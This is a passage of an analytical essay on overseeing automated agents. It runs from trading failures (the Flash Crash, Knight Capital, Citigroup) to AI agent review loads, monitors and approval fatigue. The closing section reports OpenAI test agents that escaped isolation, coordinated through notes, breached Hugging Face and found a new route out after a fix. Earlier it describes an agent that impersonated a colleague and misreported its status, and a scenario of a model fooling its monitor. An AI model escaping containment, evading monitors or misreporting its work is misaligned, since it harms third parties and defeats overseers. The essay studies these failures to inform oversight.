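| about 2:49 | The E-mini price has risen by more than 40 points since the halt |
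| about 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The Dow figures come from the SEC's testimony to Congress that month. Terrence Duffy, chairman of the company that runs the futures exchange, said in his own testimony that the E-mini price dropped 12.75 points in about 500 milliseconds, on sales of only 1,100 contracts (Duffy, 2010). The gap between the best prices for buyers and sellers then widened sharply for less than a millisecond, and the exchange's computers paused the market.

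The halt did not depend on a supervisor, who could not have investigated anything in five seconds. IFM (2011), an educational body for the futures industry, explains that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange would not complete any trades. This gave new buyers time to arrive before the next sale. The exchange lengthened the interval between trades, d, for everyone at once, which slowed the programs down without the exchange needing to know which one was at fault.

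Prices began to recover as soon as trading resumed. The gap between buyers' and sellers' prices quickly returned to normal, according to FIA, a futures industry association. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that an advisory committee to the two regulators concluded that the pause had worked well. This is good evidence, but it comes from one afternoon, and the exchange's rule takes effect only after an extreme fall, when bargain hunters might have turned up anyway.

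The halt also did little at first to support share prices, since shares traded on other exchanges. The Dow kept falling for about a minute and a half after the futures market began to recover. The joint report found more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from their values a few minutes earlier. Exchanges cancelled those trades that evening. The Dow did not fall far enough to trigger the market-wide halt then in force.

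Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 E-mini trading accounts into six groups and found that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made the swings worse. The fund company's program did damage without being especially fast. It sold about 60 contracts a second, so a trader who took one minute to notice a problem and cancel the order would have let through another 3,750 contracts, worth about $200 million. The program was also carrying out its instruction exactly, much like Wiener's bottle factory, so someone watching it would first have had to decide that the instruction was wrong.

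### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight's failure, by contrast, was a plain malfunction. In 2003 the firm stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. A counter had stopped Power Peg from sending more child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch for small investors. The new code reused the setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers, and the firm had no rule requiring a colleague to check. When the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. Orders that reached the eighth server activated Power Peg, which now had no working counter and kept sending child orders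 long after it had filled the parent orders.

Knight's staff could have caught the mistake earlier. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening, a Knight system sent a group of employees 97 automated emails that mentioned SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, staff generally did not read such messages, and nobody acted on them. The overseers had an hour and a half to fix the servers before the program made its first bad trade, so this was a failure of coverage, as when the Colonial Office missed Frere's sentence about an ultimatum.

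After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building in an account that held trades the firm's systems could not match to orders. The account also held positions from other sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the shares were coming from. Their monitoring tool sent no automatic warnings, did not show the limits on each account, and lagged when trading was heavy. According to a press account quoted on Slashdot, a technology news site, officials at the exchange first called Knight at about 9:35 and had to call several times before they decided to shut the firm off.

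Knight's technicians meanwhile searched for the fault with the router still connected to the market. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which switched on Power Peg there too and made the problem worse. Knight had no written procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight had disabled the program by 10:15, according to Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012).

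The SEC (2013) counted more than 4 million orders sent in those 45 minutes in response to 212 customer orders. That is about 1,500 orders a second, or one every 0.7 milliseconds. T was 45 minutes for the earliest orders, so R was about 4 million if the router is treated as a single agent. The table shows the effect a quicker response would have had at the same average order rate.

| Time taken to stop the router | Orders sent by then (R) |
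|---|---|
| 1 second | about 1,500 |
| 1 minute | about 90,000 |
| 5 minutes, when the exchange first called | about 440,000 |
| 45 minutes, as happened | about 4 million |

The figures for short delays are probably too high, because the surge took time to build. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, reporters writing that week, found that trading volume on the exchange was only 12% above average in the first minute and peaked at 9:58, at about six times the normal level. A former high-speed trader told them that even a delay of a minute or two would have been surprising, because firms usually have a switch that stops everything at once.

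Very few of the four million orders would have worried a reviewer. The router bought and sold 397 million shares, an average of about 100 a trade, and lost more than $460 million, or about $115 a trade. The harm came from the total, which left Knight owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without having them. If only choices that could ruin the firm count as decisions, then people made all of them, perhaps two in total: to keep the router connected and to remove the new code.

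An automatic check on the total size of the positions could have stopped the router much sooner. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the trades, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The positions reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. Even if they had grown at a hundredth of that pace at first, they would have passed the limit within a minute and a half. One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses exceeded a limit, so the firm knew how to build such a control.

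### Halts triggered by prices

After May 2010 the SEC extended automatic halts to individual shares. If a share's price moved 10% within five minutes, all US exchanges stopped trading it for five minutes. The SEC said the pause would help attract new traders and establish a reasonable price. The halts first applied to the largest companies, and in September 2010 they were extended to the roughly 1,000 companies in the Russell 1000 index and to some exchange-traded funds, which investors can trade like shares. The SEC also gave exchanges more objective rules for cancelling mistaken trades.

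These halts were in force on the day of Knight's failure, and Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, said they had helped to limit its impact (statement reproduced by the law firm CMS, 2012). They cannot have limited it very much, because the losses continued for 45 minutes and Knight's trades made up more than half the volume in 37 shares whose prices moved by over 10%. Price halts do little to stop a program that trades too much without moving prices quickly, and they protect other investors from extreme prices more than they protect a firm from its own software.

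When a halt begins only after a wild trade, someone still has to deal with that trade. On 31 March 2011 ten exchange-traded funds had a small crash. The broker Instinet (2011) cited it in arguing for a proposed replacement for these halts, called Limit Up-Limit Down, which prevents trades outside a band around a share's recent price. Instinet favoured the proposal mainly because exchanges would have fewer trades to cancel afterwards, and regulators did adopt it. Market-wide halts now take effect when prices fall by 7%, 13% and 20%, and the fall on 6 May 2010 would have reached the first of these thresholds.

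Fixed thresholds can halt trading even when a fall is a sensible response to bad news. The committee that praised the five-second pause warned that it might be too short after a major event. But a longer halt doesn't change the news, and investors who expect one may hurry to sell before it starts. China introduced market-wide halts at the beginning of January 2016, and its regulator suspended them after they closed the market early on two days in the first week.

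### Limits on orders before they leave

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires a broker's systems to block certain orders before they reach the market. These include orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit, orders with the wrong price or size, and apparent duplicates. This is prior approval by a machine, and it adds almost no delay to trading. It is also a stronger form of standing instruction than the Dutch directors' ban on blockading Surat, which Van der Lijn could ignore, because a router cannot send an order that a working limit blocks.

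Knight was already subject to the rule when it failed. Its compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and judged them good enough, but the review mainly listed the controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not cover what would happen if SMARS went wrong. One control blocked orders priced more than 9.5% away from the market, but it did not apply to orders received before the opening for the opening auction, and all 212 orders were of that kind. In October 2011 a trading desk had lost nearly $7.5 million by using test data in live trading, and Knight had fixed only that problem. The SEC fined the firm $12 million in its first case under the rule.

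Ten years later, the American bank Citigroup had working limits but let people override many of them. On 2 May 2022 a trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. According to the regulator's account, reported in FX News Group's *FCA fines Citigroup Global Markets Limited £27.7M*, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the order and let the remaining $189 billion go to a trading program.

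The order set off 711 warnings, according to a notice from the Bank of England. Of these, 65 were "hard" blocks, which a trader could not override, and the rest were "soft" blocks, which a trader could. The warnings appeared in one window that showed 18 lines at a time, so reading them all would have taken about 40 screens. The software let the trader dismiss the soft blocks without scrolling down, and the trader did. The hard blocks held, but the software's design encouraged approval fatigue, and the check that depended on the trader's attention failed.

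The trading program limited the damage by selling in portions. Before the trader cancelled the rest, it had sold $1.4 billion, which was less than 1% of the order it had received but 24 times the intended sale. The Independent's *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in ‘fat-finger’ error* reported total fines of £61.6 million and quoted one regulator's criticism of "ineffective" real-time monitoring.

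A firm could make every limit absolute, but it would then block some legitimate large orders. Somebody has to choose the limits beforehand and review them as the business changes. At Knight and Citigroup, staff made the important decisions long before the bad orders, when they chose which limits to connect and which ones a trader could dismiss. Another person has time to check decisions like these.

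### Why such rules suit trading

A trading program does a narrow job and outputs only a few details, such as which share to trade, how many, and at what price. A computer can therefore compare the orders leaving a router with those that entered it, without understanding why a customer wanted the shares. The SEC said this was one of the controls Knight should have had. Every order also has to pass through a broker and an exchange, so there is an obvious place to put the check.

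The harm is mostly financial, so it is possible to limit the total. The losses can still be serious. Knight needed emergency financing within days and merged with another firm, GETCO, in July 2013. Its orders also meant worse prices for some investors and better prices for others.

Some of the trades could be reversed, whereas a war started by a colonial governor rarely can be. But in May 2010 the exchanges cancelled only trades at least 60% away from earlier prices, so an investor who had sold at half price bore the loss. After Knight's failure, the New York exchange found irregular trading in 148 stocks and cancelled some trades in only six of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big losses from trading glitch send Knight Capital shares plunging*.

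The faulty programs also could not look for ways around a limit. A rule that blocked Power Peg's orders would have blocked them every time, because the program would have kept trying to send the same kind of order. There is no dispute about what the router should have done, because an order to buy 500 shares has one correct total. A broad task given to an AI agent may have no comparable number to check.

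## AI agents working for people in 2026, and projections of larger numbers

The AI agents that companies used in 2026 wrote software, drafted contracts and prepared accounts. A computer could have checked the orders from Knight's router, but someone usually had to read the agents' work to know whether it was right. The most detailed figures on how much reading that takes come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and relies on them heavily for its own work.

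### Six agent hours for every employee hour

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) examines how the company's work changed as its staff took up agents. In August 2026, interactive agents, meaning those that an employee directs, worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary. These figures leave out agents that ran entirely on their own. They measure activity, and an agent hour does not correspond to a fixed amount of human work.

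The interactive agents spent about 80% of their time waiting for a person. For some of that time, the employee was probably in a meeting or asleep, and an agent may sometimes have been waiting for its next task rather than for permission.

An agent makes no decisions while it waits for a person, so waiting keeps the speed ratio, R, low. In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic studied earlier, the agent took about ten actions for each instruction and then stopped. R was therefore about ten, whether the person came back in a minute or the next morning.

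The wait also limits what faster agents can achieve. Even with an infinitely fast agent, a session that now takes ten hours would still take eight. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* explains this with Amdahl's law, a computing rule that the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. It reports that human code review had become the slowest part at Anthropic. To get much more from its agents, a company has to reduce their waiting, usually by having them ask people less often.

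One employee described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention", which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) used as a headline. An engineer quoted by Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, compared the agents to children who sound equally alarmed whether they want a juice box opened or are bleeding. Hochstein, who writes about software failures, traces this to an old finding that a machine can't judge when to interrupt if it has no model of what its human partner is doing.

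Staff responded by building tools to manage the agents. One employee set up an agent to sort requests from other agents, and others had one agent review another's output or gave agents performance reviews. The share of interactive sessions spent on such "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%, and reached 29% in the infrastructure group. An agent that sorts requests does roughly what Batavia did when it condensed the trading posts' reports into one letter for the Dutch directors. It saves the reader time, but the reader depends on what it passes on.

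A product design team that used to write short texts for the company's website handed that job to Claude in the spring. The team moved on to writing prompts and tests for the model, which are in effect standing instructions.

Anthropic sells the product it studied, and it published the results in October, when it was expected to list on the stock market, possibly as soon as November. Researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the study's motives and framing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026). Anthropic's staff also have unusually easy access to the newest models, so other companies may look quite different. The figures on reading time are less likely to be skewed in Anthropic's favor, because they show a company producing far more than its staff can check.

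It is harder to say whether the unchecked work was worse. The study compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. The adopters' code output rose a great deal, and people deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than human-written code. But engineers did not adopt agents at random, as the study acknowledges, and those keenest to use them may also have been the most careful. Colleagues can reverse a change only after noticing a problem, so a low reversal rate is weaker evidence of quality when nobody has time to read the code.

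### Reading a week of output

The study estimated how long an employee would need just to read what their agents wrote in a week. It assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute and 0.75 words per token, the unit in which language models produce text. The hours for a department are therefore

hours = tokens × 0.75 / (250 × 60)

Hochstein lists the results for four groups of staff. The word and token counts below come from running the formula backwards. The last two columns show how much an employee could read in a full 40-hour week of reading, and in a week with eight hours set aside for it.

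| Group | Hours to read one week's output | Words | Tokens | Share read in 40 hours | Share read in 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 180,000 | 240,000 | all | 67% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 390,000 | 520,000 | all | 31% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 645,000 | 860,000 | 93% | 19% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 6.4 million | 8.5 million | 9% | 2% |

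An engineer who did nothing but read would cover about 9% of the output, or 40% by reading around the clock. A lawyer could in principle read everything, but would have only 14 hours a week left for other work.

Some of the assumptions make the estimate too high and others make it too low. Checking a program or a contract takes longer than reading it at 250 words a minute, a comfortable pace for ordinary prose. But code uses more tokens per word than prose, so 0.75 probably overstates the number of words. Much of the output also doesn't need to be read, such as drafts the agent later replaced. An engineer who reads the right 2% may catch more of the serious mistakes than one who reads an arbitrary 9%.

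Engineers fall far behind in reading their agents' output because each of them has several agents working at once. At 19 agent hours for each employee hour, an engineer working 40 hours a week has agents working 760. Reading the output of those 760 hours would take 424 hours, or about 33 minutes per agent hour. At the company-wide ratio of 6 to 1, the same reading time comes to about 1 hour 45 minutes per agent hour. The true figure for engineers and researchers together probably lies between these two, so one person reading full time could roughly keep up with one agent, or fall somewhat behind.

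Waiting also limits the agents' output. If they worked at the same pace without waiting, they could in theory write five times as much, and a week of output from one engineer's agents would take about 2,100 hours to read.

Machines already do part of the checking. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a retrospective analysis which found that automated review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website before release. Meanwhile, the amount of code to check keeps growing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025.

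### Thirty thousand agents at once

In September 2026 Anthropic also began to publish figures on how it oversees its agents, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It said it would bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to verify such measurements, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. 杨's *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at once on research and engineering, and that the company analysed more than a billion of their decisions.

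These two numbers give a decision interval, d. August has about 2.7 million seconds, so 30,000 agents working throughout the month would work about 80 billion agent-seconds. Dividing that by a billion decisions gives a d of about 80 seconds for each agent. This assumes that 30,000 is an average and that both numbers cover the same agents. If 30,000 was a peak, d is shorter.

With hourly checks, R is then about 45, and about 1.35 million decisions are outstanding by the end of the hour. With daily checks, R is about 1,080, and about 32 million decisions are outstanding by the end of the day.

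Most of these agents probably had no employee directing them. Anthropic had more than 3,500 employees in October, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. If each worked 40 hours a week, with six hours of interactive agent work for every hour of their own, the interactive agents would work about 840,000 hours a week, equivalent to 5,000 agents running around the clock. That leaves about 25,000 of the 30,000 unaccounted for. The two counts may define a working agent differently, so this estimate is rough, but the 6 to 1 ratio seems to badly understate how much agent work there is to oversee.

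Anthropic's automated monitoring can stop a decision before it takes effect, which makes it a form of prior approval by machine. In August it blocked about 0.002% of decisions (one in 47,000), or about 690 a day. At five minutes each, seven people could look into all of them.

The block rate does not measure the mistakes that the monitor let through. 杨 similarly notes that it is not a rate of errors or of dangerous behaviour. A low rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses things.

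If Anthropic matched the estimate by Pistillo and colleagues for the leading companies, people reviewed fewer than 100,000 of the billion decisions that month. Reading all of them in a month, at ten seconds each, would take about 11,200 people working eight hours a day, every day. Anthropic's entire staff of 3,500 could read about 31% if they did nothing else.

Reviewing only the consequential decisions would be more realistic. Anthropic's earlier study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, looked at agents that customers ran through the company's public interface and classified 0.8% of their actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the same share held for Anthropic's own agents, they would make about 260,000 irreversible decisions a day. Spending a minute on each would take about 540 people, more than a seventh of the staff. The share may well differ, because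 agents that write code inside a company may take fewer irreversible actions than agents that deal with customers. An overseer would also need a reliable way to identify the irreversible actions in advance.

Agents are also doing a growing share of the planning. By August, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" here means that people set the general direction and supervised while the AI did most of the work. Claude was not yet fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

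### How long agents run before a person steps in

Many organisations kept their agents under much closer control. Pan, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed developers for 20 case studies and surveyed people working on 86 deployed systems, across 26 fields. They found 68% of the systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Developers said their hardest problem was getting agents to behave correctly every time. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), which cites the study, interprets the short runs as a deliberate limit that keeps systems stable.

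A step limit caps R directly. An agent that must stop after ten steps can't make an eleventh decision before someone answers the first, even if the answer takes a week. The drawback is the idle time seen at Anthropic. The survey is at least a year old, and the systems in it may run longer now.

Anthropic's autonomy study, published in February 2026, measured the length of Claude Code's turns, where a turn runs from a person's instruction until the agent stops. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Software engineering was also the largest use of agents, making up nearly half of the tool calls in the public interface, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

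Converting minutes into decisions requires an action rate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that took 98 actions in 22 minutes, or one every 13.5 seconds. At that rate, an agent takes about three actions in a typical 45-second turn and 200 in a 45-minute turn, so R ranges from about 3 to about 200.

Only two of those 98 actions changed anything outside the agent, and both went badly. The agent worked in a simulated software company, and its task was to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. Instead of looking Turner up, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply, so an overseer who read only the latest status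 message would have seen just an agent waiting for a colleague. Counting only the renaming and the message, d is 11 minutes instead of 13.5 seconds.

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The first error typically came 18% of the way through a run, and the visible failure followed after a median gap of 67% of the run. On a 45-minute run, that gap would be about half an hour. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the failure, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

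These runs were all failures, so they can't show how often agents fail. A copy of Claude also annotated them, though its account of where errors began was broadly compatible with earlier human labels. The findings still suggest that checking an agent's final answer is a poor substitute for checking its early decisions, because by the time the failure shows, the agent has built most of its work on the mistake.

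### Approval fatigue

People who use coding agents a lot tend to stop approving each action. In Anthropic's data, new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to more than 40% by the time they had used it for about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

Experienced users may have learned to supervise better, by letting the agent work and stepping in when something looked wrong. Their higher rate of interruptions supports the idea that they moved from approving actions beforehand to reviewing them later. They may also have grown tired of clicking to approve actions. Both explanations can be true of the same person, and the data do not show whether these users interrupted at the right moments.

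Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities that overseeing requires, and they fear the damage is lasting. Part of the trouble is that users trying to get a task done must also judge whether each step is safe, what it might lead to and whether it fits the plan. They have to do this from a long stream of reasoning, commands and results that arrives faster than anyone can read it.

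Under that load people take shortcuts. In one study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers trusted the agent to follow its stated plan and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both habits are usually reasonable, but the Turner agent's messages would have reassured anyone who relied on them.

Attention is harder to sustain when nearly all requests are harmless. If the rate at which Anthropic's monitor blocked decisions were also the true rate of bad ones, a reviewer who looked at one decision every ten seconds for eight hours a day would meet a bad one about once every 16 working days. In the roughly three weeks between bad decisions, approving everything without looking would give the same results as careful reading. At that rate, someone who read as many agent decisions as the Citigroup trader had warnings would most likely find none worth stopping.

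The longer-term worry is loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues take the idea from Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice and awareness its operator has, so the operator is least prepared at the rare moment when the machine needs help. Mitchell and colleagues collect studies in which people who relied on AI became less critical and less watchful. They also warn of a feedback loop, in which careless approval could train the next model to produce careless work, because developers train models partly on people's judgements.

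There is good reason to expect fatigue among people who approve agents' actions all day, but much less evidence on how quickly their judgement declines or whether it recovers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that reviews other people's research, much of it on chatbots, essay writing or older kinds of automation. Some of the accounts of developers losing concentration are self-reports. The brain measurements it mentions are preliminary and come from people writing essays with AI.

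Its proposed remedies resemble the rules for pilots and other operators of automated machines. Developers would add deliberate pauses at important points and design screens that help an overseer catch up on what the agent has done. Employers would rotate reviewers, train them to notice their own fatigue, and have them keep practising the work they check. All of these take time, which reviewers at Anthropic lack. The median employee there already spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago.

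Hiring could add to the problem. At Anthropic, junior people fell from 27% of new technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, while managers looked for judgement and the ability to work independently. Hochstein points out that an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of senior engineers. Anthropic is hiring fast and can recruit experienced people trained elsewhere. If many companies hired as few juniors, fewer people would learn to write the code that agents now write, and so fewer could tell when it was wrong.

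### The largest groups

Apart from the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the largest groups of agents that developers have described worked on scientific problems. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that nine agents had run an AI safety research project largely by themselves, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing results on a forum. According to The Next Web, the agents worked a combined 800 hours, cost about $18,000, and closed 97% of a performance gap, of which two human researchers had closed 23% in a week.

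In September the company said that about 950 agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. About 10,000 agents reportedly worked on a single mathematics problem.

The table below compares the three groups at one decision every 80 seconds, the rate estimated for Anthropic's platform. The middle columns assume that nobody intervened until the end.

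| Group | Hours per agent | R | Outstanding decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 agents, safety research | 89 | about 4,000 | about 36,000 |
| 950 agents, DNA search | 21 | about 950 | about 900,000 |
| 10,000 agents, mathematics | for each hour without review | 45 | 450,000 |

The small group had by far the highest ratio, because each of its agents ran for days. The DNA search had a ratio similar to the governor's illustrative 550, but took less than a day. That ratio assumes nobody intervened, which is doubtful. CNN reported in October 2026 that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist whose former research group in Copenhagen had made a similar unpublished finding, thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. If someone redirected the agents every hour, R would have been 45.

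A scientific search is also easier to review afterward than most work. If agents make 900,000 decisions while looking for an enzyme, the overseer can test the result in a laboratory without reading them all, provided that the agents did nothing harmful along the way.

### The AI 2027 scenario

Forecasters had been imagining much larger numbers of agents. The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project in Berkeley, California. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) calls it viral. The scenario follows an invented company, OpenBrain, month by month as it uses AI to speed up its own AI research.

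In the scenario *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3 in March 2027, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers each working at 30 times normal speed. By September it has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which think about 50 times as fast as people, so each copy does roughly a year of work every week.

R for the scenario is calculated on the assumption that a person doing this work would make one decision a minute, so a copy at 30 times human speed makes one every two seconds. In every row of the table, an overseer checks once an hour.

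| Case | Copies at once | d | R | Outstanding decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026, measured | 30,000 | 80 seconds | 45 | 1.35 million |
| *AI 2027*, for March 2027 | 200,000 | 2 seconds | 1,800 | 360 million |
| *AI 2027*, for September 2027 | 300,000 | 1.2 seconds | 3,000 | 900 million |

Anthropic had about a seventh as many agents as the scenario has for March 2027 and a tenth as many as it has for September. Its speed ratio was lower than the scenario's by a factor of 40 to 67, and its number of outstanding decisions was lower by a factor of several hundred, so most of the gap in outstanding decisions comes from speed. If the real interval at Anthropic was closer to the 13.5 seconds that Wang and colleagues recorded, R would be about 270 and the scenario's speed ratio would be 7 to 11 times higher.

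Anthropic measured the pace of agents' work, not the speed at which they think. An agent that waits ten minutes for a test to finish makes no decisions in that time, however fast the model is. The scenario's copies would also have to wait for experiments to finish, so one decision every 1.2 seconds is probably too high a rate for them. The reading figures also support a lower rate. If an hour of one agent's output takes between half an hour and two hours to read, current agents write about as fast as people read, and a copy that was 50 times as fast would need dozens of readers.

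In the scenario AI 2027, people cannot follow what the models are doing, so the fictional company OpenBrain has copies of Agent-3 monitor Agent-4. This fails because Agent-4 is more capable than Agent-3 and can make itself look good to its monitor. Anthropic already relies on automated monitoring to check most of what its agents do, though so far people can still investigate every action the monitoring blocks.

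The number of agents could quickly catch up with the scenario. Agents of all kinds first worked more hours than Anthropic's employees in March 2026, and by August interactive agents alone were working six hours for every hour employees worked. If the 30,000 agents also multiplied by six in five months, there would be about 180,000 in January 2027, close to the scenario's figure for March. This extrapolates from two data points at one company during its fastest growth, and a shortage of chips or of people to direct the agents could slow the increase. Each agent's speed is harder to project because none of these measurements tracks it over time.

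## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, without being told to. OpenAI had set up the test to keep the agents from reaching one another or the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. On 19 July OpenAI received the alert that led it to the agents, and the next day it found evidence that they might be the attackers.

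The totals come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI going through the records.

### The test

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can break into software. OpenAI started tens of thousands of them, some with enough computing budget to run for days. It switched off safeguards that its public products have, to measure what the models could do without them. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

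Many of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to fool the program that graded their work, and hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face. Many already had the right answers but believed the program would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

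The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also had permission to change some of the company's code, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in software it shipped, as Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

### Who noticed, and when

All times below are in Coordinated Universal Time. Most come from OpenAI's list of key events.

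| Date in 2026 | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents write a file to an internal service that supplies them with software | |
| 8 May | An agent in training tries to get round a block on internet access and fails | |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file | |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet | At about this time an OpenAI team sees agents using the notes and the internet |
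| 26-27 June | Agents gain administrator access to an internal service | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4-5 July | Agent traffic makes the service crash | Staff open a security incident and take the service offline |
| 7-8 July | Agents are back on the internet at 00:06 on the 8th and set up a new message board that day | OpenAI restarts its tests on the 7th |
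| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain private data from Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detects the attack on about this date |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop at once | |
| 13 July | The last action that Hugging Face recovered comes at 14:14 | Hugging Face cuts off access |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an unknown attacker |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Agents are breaking into OpenAI's own systems | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI |
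| 19 July, 17:37 | | OpenAI begins to stop the test |
| 20 July | | OpenAI finds the link and informs Hugging Face |

The file of 20 April is the agents' first known departure from what OpenAI intended, because the service was meant only for fetching software. The note of 12 May is the first sign that a person could easily have read. OpenAI staff saw part of the problem three times before the break-in, in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. One team saw the notes in May and a different team handled the crash in July. The leaders of the July response did not understand that agents were communicating with one another. They treated the crash as a security fault and repaired it.

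Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system that uses a language model to pick out real threats from routine security alerts. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. That puts the detection at about 11 July, the day the agents got in.

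The number of agents had already fallen sharply before Hugging Face locked them out. METR found that many, including all eleven main coordinators of the attack, had stopped by early on 12 July. It could not establish why, but it suspects that some outside process killed them, because they all stopped at the same time and had not been discussing a shared deadline. Nothing suggests that a person stopped them in response to the attack.

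### The review cycle

Hugging Face was not the agents' principal, but it could stop what they were doing in its systems. The length of the review cycle, T, therefore depends on which company's response counts and which act marks the start of the cycle.

| From | To | T |
|---|---|---|
| The agents obtain Hugging Face's data | Hugging Face cuts off access | 58 hours |
| The agents obtain Hugging Face's data | OpenAI begins to stop the test | 205 hours |
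| The agents regain internet access on 8 July | OpenAI begins to stop the test | 11.7 days |
| An agent leaves the first note on 12 May | OpenAI takes the service offline on 5 July | 54 days |

The 58 hours is an estimate, because it takes the last recovered action as the moment of the lock-out. The other three figures come directly from OpenAI's logged times.

OpenAI was unaware of the attack for nearly all of the 205 hours. After the alert on 19 July, staff took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the agents, less than 3% of the total. In the other OpenAI incident, which Pistillo and colleagues use as their example, most of the delay came after a person had started the review.

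OpenAI lists eight key events in the five and a half hours between the alert and the order to stop, or about one every 40 minutes. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords, and created an administrator account for themselves, which staff deleted about eight hours later.

The 54-day cycle ended in a correction that did not last. Staff took the service offline and rebuilt it within a day, blocking the route the agents had used. The agents were back on the internet about three hours after the earliest test runs in METR's data began. Knight Capital's faulty router would have kept sending the same blocked order, but these agents looked for and found another way out.

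### Decisions before an answer

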